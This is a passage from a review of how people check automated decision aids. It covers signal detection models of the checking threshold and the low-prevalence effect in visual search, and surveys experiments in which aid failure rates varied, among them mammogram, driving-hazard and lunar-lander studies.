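In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes, each missed error loses 600 minutes, and repairing a detected error takes ten, so q† is 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. A person who knows that 12% of outputs are wrong should spend 13 minutes checking each one and will miss 7% of the errors. If the person knows that only 1% are wrong, they should spend less than a minute on each and will miss 85% of the errors.

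Multiplying the failure prevalence by the conditional error rate gives 0.85% in both cases. A better aid saves this person time but doesn't reduce the number of uncaught errors until failures become so rare that checking stops. An analyst who applied the 7% error rate from a trial with 12% failures to an aid with 1% failures would predict uncaught errors in about 0.07% of outputs, a twelfth of the figure in Lijo's model. The rate of uncaught errors stays exactly constant because of the exponential assumption. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the rate drifted as the aid improved.

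### The argument that rare checking is rational

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this kind of reasoning in 2000 to challenge research on "complacency", the idea that operators of reliable automation monitor it too little. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they write that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator with several things to watch has to divide attention among them, and should check a source that rarely fails less often. Even an operator who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when that source fails. To prove complacency, researchers would therefore have to show that the operator checked less often than an optimal monitor would have, not just that the operator missed a failure.

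*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts that comparison for a flight simulation with one automated task. It assigns a penalty to each way participants could divide their attention and finds the strategy with the lowest penalty. In this model, unlike in the inequality above, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty than the other participants' monitoring, so their strategy departed from the optimum. But it became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

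Operators can still check less than they should, and one reason is that they may not bear the full loss from an error. A worker who spends the two minutes checking but bears only a tenth of the loss has a threshold of 4.2% instead of 0.42%, and will rationally skip checks that the employer or the patient would want.

Users also can't easily know that an aid is reliable enough to leave unchecked without first checking it. In Lijo's example, they would have to audit 352 outputs and find no errors to establish with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.85%. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of how often people should confirm an AI agent's steps, makes the related point that as errors become rarer, checks matter less for catching errors and more for keeping the user's trust in line with the agent's actual performance. The threshold p* does not include this benefit.

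Infrequent checking can also perpetuate itself. If an aid fails 1% of the time, a worker who checks half of its outputs and catches 80% of the errors in them finds an error in 0.4% of all outputs. A worker who mistook this for the failure rate would conclude that checking isn't worthwhile, because 0.4% is below the threshold p* of 0.42%, and would stop even though the true rate is more than twice the threshold.

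Whether the operator deserves blame makes little difference for risk analysis. If unchecked errors always go through, even a rational operator who stops checking below p* has a conditional error rate of 100% there.

### Telling the two mechanisms apart

Suppose a person with a d' of 2 checks every output, catching 84% of failures and wrongly overruling 16% of correct outputs. As failures become rarer, the share caught halves to 42%. If the person has raised the criterion, the false rejection rate should fall to 1.4%. If the person instead accepts half of the outputs unchecked, it should only halve, to 8%. Both mechanisms predict a drop, so researchers have to measure its size. This is easier when failures are rare, because there are more correct outputs to measure, but the test fails if checking never leads anyone to reject a correct output.

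In the example with skipped checks, the usual formula would give a d' of 1.2, which looks like a loss of ability even though the person is as good as before at judging the outputs they look at. But a small fall in d' is ambiguous, because Zheng and colleagues also measured lower d' when expectations shifted the criterion. They attribute this to noise in where people place the criterion.

Logs of people's checks give a more direct measure. For instance, software can record whether a physician opened the source behind an AI's answer. If people check as often as before but accept more of the errors they check, the criterion has probably moved. If they check less often but do as well as before on the outputs they check, they are skipping checks. A log can't show whether the physician read the source after opening it. Eye tracking can show whether someone looked at a gauge or a part of an X-ray,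 but people sometimes look at something without taking it in.

Researchers should look at the whole distribution of response times, because a shorter average could come from skipped checks or from expecting the aid to be right. Skipped checks should produce a cluster of acceptances too fast to have included any verification, but expecting the aid to be right can speed up acceptance even when people examine the evidence. Zheng and colleagues note that researchers usually model an advance cue as giving one answer a head start or as making evidence for it build up faster.

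Experimenters can also change how much effort a check takes while keeping the failure prevalence fixed. Putting the source one click away instead of five, for example, should raise the verification rate without giving people a reason to change their criterion.

Both mechanisms may operate at once, because in the formula 1 − v × s, the chance that a check catches an error (s) depends on the criterion. Suppose d' is 2, k is 0.5 and costs are equal. Reducing the failure prevalence from 12% to 1% then lowers s from 69% to 44%. If the verification rate (v) stays at 90%, the conditional error rate rises from 38% to 60%. If v also falls to 50%, the conditional error rate rises to 78%.

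### Behaviour follows the perceived failure rate

People don't know p, so what they do depends on the failure rate they perceive. Zheng and colleagues, for example, told participants that one side was three times as likely to be correct as the other, which implies 75%, but this cue was right on only 66% of trials. Participants got no feedback on their answers, and their criteria were the same in both halves of the experiment.

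With equal costs, an ideal observer with a d' of 2 would miss 40% of failures when expecting the 18% failure rate that Skitka's students perceived, and 65% when expecting the true 6%. (The resemblance to the students' omission and commission rates is accidental, because the d' of 2 is invented.)

Lijo calculates the time lost to such misjudgments. If a person believes that an aid fails a tenth as often as it does, and would still do some checking if that were true, ten times as many errors go undetected. The extra loss is 6.7κ minutes per task, or about 33 minutes in the example. Overestimating the failure rate tenfold adds a loss of only 1.4κ minutes, or seven minutes in the example, because it leads to unnecessary checking but not to more errors.

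Lijo tested how belief about the error rate affects checking, using an AI model that reviewed drafts containing nine figures each. When the model was told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per draft than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts rather than none. Because the reviewer was an AI model, the result is only suggestive for people.

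The perceived failure rate can also differ from case to case, especially if the aid displays its confidence. Participants in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues made less effort when the AI was confident, although this only slightly reduced the quality of their own information. People may therefore scrutinize an aid's confident mistakes less than we would expect from its average failure rate.

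## Visual search and screening experiments on rare targets

Psychologists have mostly studied the effects of rarity in tasks without decision aids. In a typical visual-search experiment, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, and the researcher varies how often the target appears. Looking for a problem that an aid has missed is a similar task, so these experiments offer evidence on how far people move their criterion as failures become rarer.

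### More misses when targets are rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool. As Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) recount, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but up to 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this increase in misses, called the low-prevalence effect, in searches for lines, for letters, and for weapons in baggage scans.

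Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains why the experiment used volunteers instead of radiologists. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, and a radiologist might read thousands of cases in a year but not in an afternoon. The volunteers judged 2,000 images at the low prevalence, and at 1% only 20 of these would contain a tool. (Wolfe's review gives the low prevalence as 2%, which would mean 40.)

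In a later experiment, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022, *Taking prevalence effects on the road*) showed 16 drivers dashboard videos lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. The drivers got feedback after every answer. They missed 18.2% of hazards when half of the clips contained one and 39.7% when 4% did, while their false-alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Their sensitivity (d') did not change significantly (2.31 and 2.53), but their criterion (c) rose from 0.24 to 0.99.

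An ideal observer with the same d' would have raised the criterion by about 1.3, so the actual rise of 0.75 was about 0.57 of the optimal shift (the shift fraction, k). In another experiment, 32 drivers missed 36.6% of hazards at a prevalence of 10% and 56.9% at 1%. The criterion rose by about 0.45, compared with an optimal rise of about 1.0 if d' stayed near 2.4, so k was about 0.45. People may therefore still make roughly half of the optimal shift at prevalences as low as 1%. The second estimate is rough because each driver saw only five hazards at the lower prevalence.

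Half of the 32 drivers had read a warning that people often miss targets they rarely find. The warning made no significant difference, although groups of 16 are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) lists other remedies that failed, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Two remedies did reduce misses: inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and falsely telling people that they had missed targets. Both also increased false alarms, as expected if they lowered the criterion without improving d'.

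Another team suggested that people press "absent" out of habit and would correct themselves if they could. Peltier and Becker note that later experiments did not replicate this. When Kosovicheva and colleagues let drivers change their answers, the drivers still missed 34.1% of hazards at 4% prevalence and 18.0% at 50% prevalence.

### Judging an item and giving up the search

In 2010, Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that prevalence affects two thresholds. The identification threshold, which corresponds to the criterion, is how much evidence a person needs to call an item a target. The quitting threshold is how long a person searches before deciding there is nothing to find. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner.

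Wolfe and Van Wert varied target prevalence in a smooth wave between 100% and 0. People's decision criterion shifted with prevalence, and when nearly every image contained a target, they made more false alarms and fewer misses. The effect of rarity therefore seems to be gradual, with no threshold.

The driving experiments mainly tested the identification threshold, because viewers cannot quit early on a clip that lasts a third of a second. In most searches, people can also stop too soon. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects in each image as prevalence falls. Peltier and Becker had 141 students search for a T among 23 similar shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. Students who searched longer before answering "absent" were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. This fits the idea that early quitting causes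 misses, although better searchers could differ in other ways.

The same students also did the task at 50% prevalence. Their average accuracy, measured as hits minus false alarms, was 0.56 at 50% prevalence and 0.40 at 10%, but students' scores at the two prevalences had a correlation of 0.67. If tests of decision aids behave similarly, a trial with frequent failures could identify the people most likely to miss failures even if it gives the wrong error rate.

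The two-threshold model assumes that people always answer "absent" when they stop searching without finding a target. In a second paper, *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, Peltier and Becker (2017) question this assumption because false alarms are very common when targets are frequent. People may sometimes guess "present" simply because most images contain a target. In a trial where an aid fails half the time, participants could likewise overrule it on a guess and be scored as catching errors they never noticed. Such guesses would be less common with a dependable aid.

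### A meta-analysis of 62 comparisons

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low target prevalence (1% to 30%) with a medium one (40% to 60%). They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation and corrected for small samples. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence value, so a negative g for the criterion means that people required more evidence when targets were rare.

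| | g | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion (c) | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect, and the prediction interval gives the likely range of the effect in a new study. A new study should therefore find a higher criterion at low prevalence, but the shift could range from negligible to very large.

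The average change in sensitivity (d') was not reliably different from zero. Quitting a search early should lower the measured d', as skipping checks does, so early quitting probably explains only a small part of the extra misses in these studies. It could explain more in individual tasks, because the prediction interval for d' is wide.

Shifts were about one standard deviation larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right (b = −0.97, 95% confidence interval −1.86 to −0.08). Feedback given only after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all six estimates for it came from one publication. The shift grew by 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference between the two prevalences. Caruso and colleagues found no significant differences between novices and professionals or between types of image.

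The g of −1.80 is measured in standard deviations of the studies' scores, so an analyst cannot put it directly into a formula for c. Converting it requires the raw standard deviation, which varies from study to study. The drivers' rise of 0.75 in c is easier to use, but it comes from only 16 people.

The average shift may also be overestimated. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish mainly striking results. Caruso and colleagues think that differences between tasks are a likelier explanation and that unpublished results would be unlikely to overturn the finding. Their argument is good support for the direction of the effect but weaker support for its size. They could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects they found, because the rest lacked the necessary data.

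### Targets below 1%

Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis were between 2% and 5%, and few studies went below 1%. Extending the fitted line to rarer targets would be a mistake, because the line is based on differences in percentage points, while the optimal criterion depends on the odds. Lowering the prevalence from 1% to 0.1% changes the odds about tenfold, but it widens the gap from a 50% condition by only 0.9 percentage points, so the line predicts an extra shift in the criterion of only 0.05 standard deviations.

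The drivers' behaviour was closer to what the odds would predict. Kosovicheva and colleagues found a significantly higher criterion at a prevalence of 1% than at 4%. Their test statistic implies a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, whereas the line predicts 0.16. This compares different groups of drivers, but it does not support the idea that the effect levels off once targets are rare.

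Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer targets, using data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of these items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players missed 73% of these, but 8% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since the rarest items could have been harder to recognise and players had little chance to learn what they looked like.

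In this game, players missed items that were individually rare, even though other illegal items were more common. Mitroff draws a parallel with mammography, where up to one examination in 100 reveals cancer but any particular sign of it may be ten times rarer. Aid failures also come in different kinds. Suppose transcription software makes a mistake in 2% of lines but confuses two drug names in only one line in 10,000. A user who is good at catching the ordinary mistakes might still miss the wrong drug. Analysts couldn't see this from the overall failure prevalence of 2%, so they should count dangerous kinds of failure separately where they can.

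### Feedback can remove or reverse the effect

People sometimes respond to rarity in the opposite way. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from purple to blue. The students said whether each dot was blue and received no feedback. As blue dots became rarer, the students started calling some dots blue that they would previously have called purple. In signal detection terms, this prevalence-induced concept change is a lower criterion.

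Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. In the dot task, the pattern persisted when the students knew that blue dots would become rarer, and even when the researchers paid them to keep their standard constant.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had 51 people do the dot task both with and without feedback. In each version, half of the first 200 dots were blue, but only 10% of the next 400 were. After the change, people called fewer dots blue when they had feedback, as in the low-prevalence effect, and more dots blue when they didn't. A second experiment, with shapes ranging from bumpy to round, gave similar results, except that people who started with the feedback version showed no concept change in the later version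 without feedback.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep some aspect of their behaviour steady. Without feedback, they can monitor only their own answers. If they notice that they are saying "blue" less often, they may think they have become too strict. With feedback, they can monitor their errors, and when targets are rare, most errors are false alarms.

The drivers' error rates show how strong this pressure can be. At a prevalence of 50%, someone who misses 18.2% of hazards and raises false alarms on 8.6% of clips without one makes about nine misses and four false alarms per 100 clips. At a prevalence of 4%, the same person responding the same way would make about 0.7 misses and eight false alarms, so the feedback would consist mostly of reprimands for false alarms.

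Kosovicheva and colleagues tested three kinds of feedback with separate groups of 16 drivers. The values of k in the table follow from their figures for c and d'.

| Feedback after each clip | Missed at 50% prevalence | Missed at 4% prevalence | Rise in c | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Only on missed hazards | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.13 | 0.09 |

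The rise without feedback was not statistically significant. These drivers were told in the instructions that hazards would be relatively rare, but this had little effect on their answers. All three groups also saw their overall accuracy every 60 trials, so even the last group had some information about its performance.

In visual search, withholding feedback usually weakens the low-prevalence effect without clearly reversing it. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar result for experts and novices who looked for cancerous blood cells. In Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people searched for a T among Ls at prevalences of 80% and 20%. With feedback, they missed more targets at the lower prevalence. Without it, they missed about as many as before but raised more false alarms.

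Expectations from earlier feedback can also outlast a change in prevalence. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, had 48 students play firefighters who removed explosive cylinders from a virtual building. Each trial had 25 cylinders, and an average of either two or six were explosive. After training, the students were accurately told whether that number would change. They removed more harmless cylinders when explosive ones became rarer than when the number stayed similar, as if they still expected the old number.

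Practice could have the same effect in a test of a decision aid. If the aid fails often during practice, participants may still distrust it in the main session, even if the instructions correctly state that it will now fail rarely. Experienced users of a dependable aid may instead start the experiment trusting the aid more than its failure rate there justifies.

### From rare targets to rare aid failures

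The low-prevalence effect is most likely to apply when an aid misses a target. Cancers are rare in screening mammograms, and rarer still in those the aid leaves unmarked. With the screening aid described earlier, about 0.06% of unmarked cases contain a cancer, compared with 0.5% of all cases. If radiologists adjust to this lower prevalence, they should miss a larger share of the cancers in unmarked cases than they would of equally hard-to-see cancers without an aid.

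The prediction for alerts depends on how often they are wrong. Most alerts from this aid are false, so readers should become quick to dismiss them, including the few that are correct. When wrong advice is rare, as with a dependable diagnostic aid, readers should require more evidence before rejecting the aid's advice and make more commission errors.

Wrong advice from an aid gives people misleading evidence, whereas a rare target in a cluttered image gives only weak evidence of its presence and can be overlooked. A false mark draws attention to a harmless spot, and a wrong diagnosis can come with a plausible explanation, like the citations that persuaded physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology trial. People who have learned to trust an aid may give its reasons more weight and become worse at telling right advice from wrong. The stable d' in visual search is therefore weak evidence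 that d' would also be stable when people judge an aid's advice.

Feedback is another important difference. In many search experiments, participants learn about every miss, whereas someone who accepts an aid's mistake may never hear about it. Rarity had little effect in the driving results without feedback, but this may not hold at work, where people do get some feedback, often one-sided. A radiologist who recalls a healthy patient will probably learn from further tests that there was no cancer, but may never learn of a cancer they missed, because the patient may not come back.

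Feedback mainly about false alarms could raise the criterion through the mechanism Lyu and colleagues propose. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest something similar about real driving, where people notice that they braked for nothing. Drivers who heard only about misses had a smaller shift than those who heard about all errors, so hearing only about false alarms, which none of the three driving conditions tested, might produce a larger one. In a workplace with such feedback, the true k could be higher than both 0.57 and 0.09, so neither is a safe estimate.

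Concept change could also occur with decision aids. An editor who rarely finds a real mistake in an AI's drafts might start to correct harmless wording. This would increase false alarms and might help the editor catch borderline errors, but it would help little with clear errors, such as a wrong date, which the editor already counts as mistakes. A test with only clear errors might not detect the change.

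Finally, the participants in these experiments had to judge every image or clip, whereas a worker can often accept an aid's output without looking at the evidence. Early quitting is the nearest equivalent in visual search, but a searcher who quits early has still looked at some of the evidence. Search experiments can therefore help to estimate how the criterion changes, but they give little information about the verification rate.

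## Experiments that varied how often the aid failed

The most direct way to find out whether people overlook more failures when failures are rare is to vary how often an aid fails and compare the conditional error rates. When the failures are missed targets, their frequency depends on two things:

silent failures as a share of cases = target prevalence × share of targets the aid misses

A researcher can therefore make silent failures rarer by improving the aid or by making targets rarer. Improving the aid is the cleaner test, because people miss rare targets more often even without an aid (the low-prevalence effect).

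### Changing the aid and leaving the targets alone

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) varied the aid's reliability. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

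The routine missed about 12% of malfunctions at the high reliability level and about 44% at the low level. Participants with constant reliability caught an average of only 33% of the malfunctions the routine missed, a conditional error rate of 67%. This rate did not differ significantly between the two levels, although the routine failed more than three times as often at the low level.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose aid switched between the two failure rates did substantially better than those whose aid kept to one rate, even though the switching aid's average failure rate lay between the two. Keeping the failure rate constant therefore seems to have done more harm than keeping it low. Most workplace aids probably fail at a steady rate, at least over a shift. Because the difference took about 20 minutes to appear, shorter trials may end before people have settled into relying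 on the aid.

When participants had only to watch for malfunctions, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the aid was. The 67% error rate thus reflects how busy people were as well as how much they trusted the aid, so it would be a poor estimate for someone who only has to check an aid's output.

The lack of a significant difference between failure rates of 12% and 44% is weak evidence that failure prevalence doesn't matter. The experiments were small, and another 1993 study by May, Molloy and Parasuraman found that detection of failures fell as the aid's reliability rose. Both failure rates may also be high enough that people keep checking the aid.

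These percentages are shares of malfunctions. An operator who watches gauges continuously doesn't handle separate cases, so there is no natural count of cases without a malfunction. To compare the 12% with the failure prevalence of a screening aid, an analyst would have to decide how many seconds of uneventful flight count as one case.

The analysis of silently degrading aids described earlier concerns whether people reported a change in reliability, not whether they followed the aid when it was wrong.

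### Making cancers rarer while the aid stays the same

*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, by Kunar, Watson and colleagues, varied target prevalence instead. The researchers pasted a picture of a cancer into some normal mammograms and asked volunteers whether each image contained one. In the first experiment, 24 volunteers worked without an aid. In the second, another 24 had an aid that drew a red box around a suspicious area. Both groups judged one set of images in which half contained a cancer and another in which 2% did.

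Each set contained 100 cancers. In both sets, the aid boxed 60 of them correctly, put the box in the wrong place for 20 and drew no box for the other 20. These 40 failures made up 20% of the 200 images in the set with frequent cancers, but only 0.8% of the 5,000 images in the other set. Volunteers knew that the box would probably contain the cancer, if there was one, but that it could also be in the wrong place or missing.

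| Cancers missed by volunteers | 50% of images have a cancer | 2% of images have a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No aid (first experiment) | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Aid boxes the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Aid boxes another area | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Aid draws no box | 1.7% | 25.8% |

Across both kinds of aid failure, the conditional error rate rose from 2.1% to 20.3%. An analyst who had only the results with frequent cancers would have expected volunteers to miss about one of the 40 cancers that the aid failed to box in the larger set, but they missed about eight. The two-factor calculation was too low by a factor of ten because it assumed the conditional error rate would stay the same.

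The rarity of aid failures may not have caused this increase, because the volunteers without an aid also missed many more cancers when cancers were rare. The z function from signal detection theory allows a fairer comparison of such different percentages. Without an aid, the miss rate rose from 0.7% to 10.2%, an increase of 1.19 in z. For cancers that the aid failed to box, the increase in z was 1.20. On this scale, the two groups' miss rates rose by nearly the same amount, so the rarity of cancers could explain the whole increase without any effect from rare aid failures.

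The comparison is rough, partly because it rests on few misses. When cancers were frequent, the volunteers without an aid missed about seven cancers in total, and those with an aid missed about 20 of the cancers the aid had failed to box. The group with an aid also judged five times as many images in the low-prevalence condition, so fatigue or boredom could have affected that group more.

But signal detection theory predicts a similar result. The odds that an image contained a cancer were 1:1 in the set with frequent cancers and 1:49 in the other set. Among images without a box, the odds fell from 20:76 to 20:3,730, which is also a 49-fold drop. An ideal observer with the same d' in both experiments would therefore raise the criterion by the same amount with or without the aid. Because the aid missed the same share of cancers in both sets, the experiment could not show whether people were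 responding to rare cancers or to rare aid failures.

### What a box meant to the volunteers

Making cancers rarer also increased the share of images with false boxes. The aid put a box on about a quarter of the cancer-free images in both sets, so false boxes appeared on 12% of all images when cancers were frequent and 23% when they were rare. Counting every kind of mistake, the aid was wrong on 32% of the images in the first set and 24% in the second. This modest improvement in overall accuracy obscures a 25-fold drop in silent failures.

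Volunteers missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place (14.8%) than when there was no box (25.8%). This may be because a misplaced box, though it could draw attention away from the cancer, also gave volunteers a reason to look longer at the image. In the set with rare cancers, 6.4% of images with a box contained a cancer somewhere, compared with 0.5% of images without a box. Volunteers took an average of 0.75 seconds to answer correctly that an image with a box contained no cancer, and 0.67 seconds when there was no box.

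In the unboxed images, volunteers with the aid also missed significantly more cancers than volunteers without it. The difference was 16 percentage points when cancers were rare and one point when they were frequent. A trial with a 20% rate of silent failures could therefore have led a hospital to conclude that the aid did almost no harm when it failed.

It is unclear whether the volunteers required more evidence before reporting a cancer or stopped looking sooner. If they required more evidence, false alarms should have fallen when cancers became rarer. They did not fall significantly, but they were already so uncommon that they could not have fallen much. Volunteers did answer "absent" faster, which is consistent with stopping sooner. They took well under a second on average, so many may barely have searched the unboxed images.

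Volunteers searching mammograms received no feedback, yet the low-prevalence effect was large. Drivers in the hazard experiments by Kosovicheva and colleagues hardly changed their behaviour without feedback, possibly because they watched brief clips and could not quit early, whereas the volunteers could stop searching whenever they liked. If so, the drivers' small shift without feedback would underestimate the effect in tasks where people can stop checking early.

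### When the low-prevalence effect disappeared

In the next experiments, Kunar and colleagues made the target less predictable. Volunteers looked for any of four cancers and four benign masses, and said which kind of mass they had found. Masses appeared in 50% or 4% of images. When volunteers had the aid, silent failures made up 20% of images when masses were frequent and 1.6% when they were rare.

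Volunteers again missed more cancers when masses were rare, but only when they worked without an aid. Because the same people had done both conditions, the researchers suspected that habits from the long session with rare masses had carried over, so they tested a new group with only frequent masses.

| | Frequent masses | Frequent masses only (new group) | Rare masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, no aid | 8.5% | — | 20.0% |
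| Cancers missed, aid boxes the cancer | 2.1% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Cancers missed, aid boxes another area | 24.8% | 17.7% | 24.4% |
| Cancers missed, aid draws no box | 13.5% | 14.6% | 16.3% |
| False alarms, no aid | 10.8% | — | 13.1% |
| False alarms, aid draws no box | 27.4% | 6.9% | 32.2% |

The low-prevalence effect vanished because volunteers missed more cancers when masses were frequent, rather than fewer when masses were rare. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people relied on the boxes at both prevalences because keeping several possible targets in mind is hard. The new group's misses also did not differ significantly from those of the group with rare masses, so the researchers ruled out carry-over as the explanation.

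The false alarms make that conclusion less certain. The new group raised false alarms on 6.9% of the unboxed images without a mass, compared with 27.4% for the first group when masses were frequent. Either the groups differed or some habit did carry over.

Although their miss rates were similar, the groups also differed in how well they could tell images with cancer from images without a mass. For the unboxed images, the average rates imply a sensitivity (d') of about 2.5 for the new group and 1.4 for the group with rare masses. If the group with rare masses had been as cautious about false alarms as the new group, it would have missed about half of the unboxed cancers instead of 16.3%. These estimates come from group averages and could change if calculated person by person. Still, the experiment is not evidence that an aid protects people from the effects of rarity.

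When the box was in the wrong place, volunteers in the first group also labelled fewer of the cancers they found as cancerous (60%, compared with 74% when there was no box). Their error rate for cancers outside a misplaced box was about 25% counting only missed masses, and about 55% counting the cancers they found but mislabelled as well.

Later experiments in the same laboratory kept the rate of silent failures at 40% of cancers and tested a strong warning. Some volunteers were told that the boxes were often incorrect and to ignore them, while others were told that the boxes were accurate and useful. When half of the images contained a cancer, volunteers who read the warning missed fewer cancers outside a misplaced box. When only 10% of images contained a cancer, the aid missed one in 4% of images, and the warning still reduced false alarms but no longer significantly reduced misses. A remedy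 that works when failures are frequent may therefore do less when they are rare.

Another experiment at 10% prevalence used written messages instead of boxes. The messages had a larger effect on volunteers' misses when every unflagged image had a message saying that cancer was absent or unlikely than when unflagged images had no message. Silent failures and wrong "all clear" messages may therefore need separate error rates, even if they are equally common.

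### Rarer targets with an aid of constant accuracy

*Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, by Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett at Wright State University, reports an experiment that kept the aid's accuracy at 95% while changing the target prevalence. The data came from 56 students who judged whether a bar on a screen was short or long. Long bars appeared on 50% of trials for one group and 10% for the other. On some trials, the aid coloured the display green to suggest "short" or red to suggest "long". Students learned after every answer whether they had been right.

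The students' criterion for calling a bar long was 0.02 when long bars were frequent and 0.57 when they were rare, a difference of 0.55. An ideal observer with a d' of about 1.9, the average across the displays, would have raised the criterion by about 1.15. The students made about 48% of that optimal shift (a k of 0.48), which is close to the values for drivers who received feedback. When long bars were rare, the criterion was about the same with and without the aid. These results are evidence that estimates of k from visual search also apply to people with an aid, though the evidence covers only a simple judgment with immediate feedback.

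The aid was equally accurate in both groups, but the frequency of each type of failure differed between them. If the 5% error rate applied equally to short and long bars, the aid called a long bar short on 2.5% of trials in one group and 0.5% in the other, and called a short bar long on 2.5% and 4.5% of trials, respectively.

The experiment is weaker evidence about automation bias because the students seem to have made little use of the aid. Anyone who followed its colour on every trial would have had a d' of about 3.3, but the students reached only 1.96 with the colour cue and 1.73 with no support. One reason may be that the colour often appeared too late. It appeared after a random delay averaging 0.68 seconds, while the students who rarely saw long bars answered in 0.46 seconds on average. At that speed, they would have answered before the colour appeared on about half of the trials with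 the aid.

Kneeland and colleagues suggest that aids could reduce the harm from rare targets by helping people tell targets from non-targets. Their measures of d' and c combine trials where the aid was right with trials where it was wrong, so an aid could improve these measures and still increase errors when it failed. In the mammogram experiments, for example, correct boxes prevented many misses, but missing boxes caused some.

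### Pilots with a perfectly reliable autopilot

*Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, by Marquez and Ramirez, reports a NASA experiment in which ten pilots each landed a simulated spacecraft on the Moon 32 times. Five pilots faced a thruster or radar failure on 25% of their landings, and the other five on 75%. The automation was 100% reliable by design, so the experiment varied target prevalence rather than how often the aid failed.

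A pilot had to notice the failure and say correctly whether it involved a thruster or the radar. Pilots who met failures on 75% of landings identified 92.5% of them and raised false alarms on 14% of the other landings. Those who met fewer failures had a false-alarm rate of 19%. Their hit rate is 87.5% in the text, but the averages in the table are 83% with the autopilot flying and 78% under manual control.

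The pilots who met more failures had a significantly higher d' (p = 0.048). In visual search, by contrast, the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues found no reliable change in d'. Practice may explain the difference. The pilots in the 75% group saw 24 failures during the test, compared with eight in the other group, so they had more chances to learn what each kind looked like. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because each group had only five pilots and the p-value was just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

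Marquez and Ramirez found no significant difference in the criterion, c, but they estimated it from the false-alarm rate alone. Calculated from the average hit and false-alarm rates, c was 0.04 to 0.19 higher when failures were less frequent, depending on which hit rate is correct. An ideal observer would have shifted it by about 1.1. Training could have reduced the shift, because all ten pilots had practised with a 50% failure rate and may have kept expecting it.

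Marquez and Ramirez recommend assessing pilots at both high and low failure frequencies. To study other influences on detection, they suggest using a single frequency, preferably a high one. This is practical for comparing two cockpit displays, but the display that performs better at a high frequency might not do so at a low one.

### A design that would separate the two causes

Researchers could separate the effects of rare targets from those of rare aid failures by varying the frequency of both in the same experiment. The table shows one such design. Each cell gives the share of targets that the aid would have to miss.

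| | Aid misses a target in 1% of cases | Aid misses a target in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Targets in 10% of cases | 10% of targets | 50% of targets |
| Targets in 50% of cases | 2% of targets | 10% of targets |

Comparing cells in a row would show the effect of failure prevalence at a fixed target prevalence, and comparing cells in a column would show the effect of target prevalence at a fixed failure prevalence. An experiment with only the two cells in which the aid misses 10% of targets would repeat the problem in the mammogram studies, where both prevalences changed together.

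The aid should also mark the same share of target-free cases in every cell. If it raises false alerts on 10% of them, the chance that an unmarked case contains a target is 1.2% or 5.8% in the top row and 2.2% or 10% in the bottom row. An ideal observer would respond to this chance alone, so failure prevalence should have a much larger effect than target prevalence. If people instead respond to how often they find any target, including those the aid marks, target prevalence could matter more.

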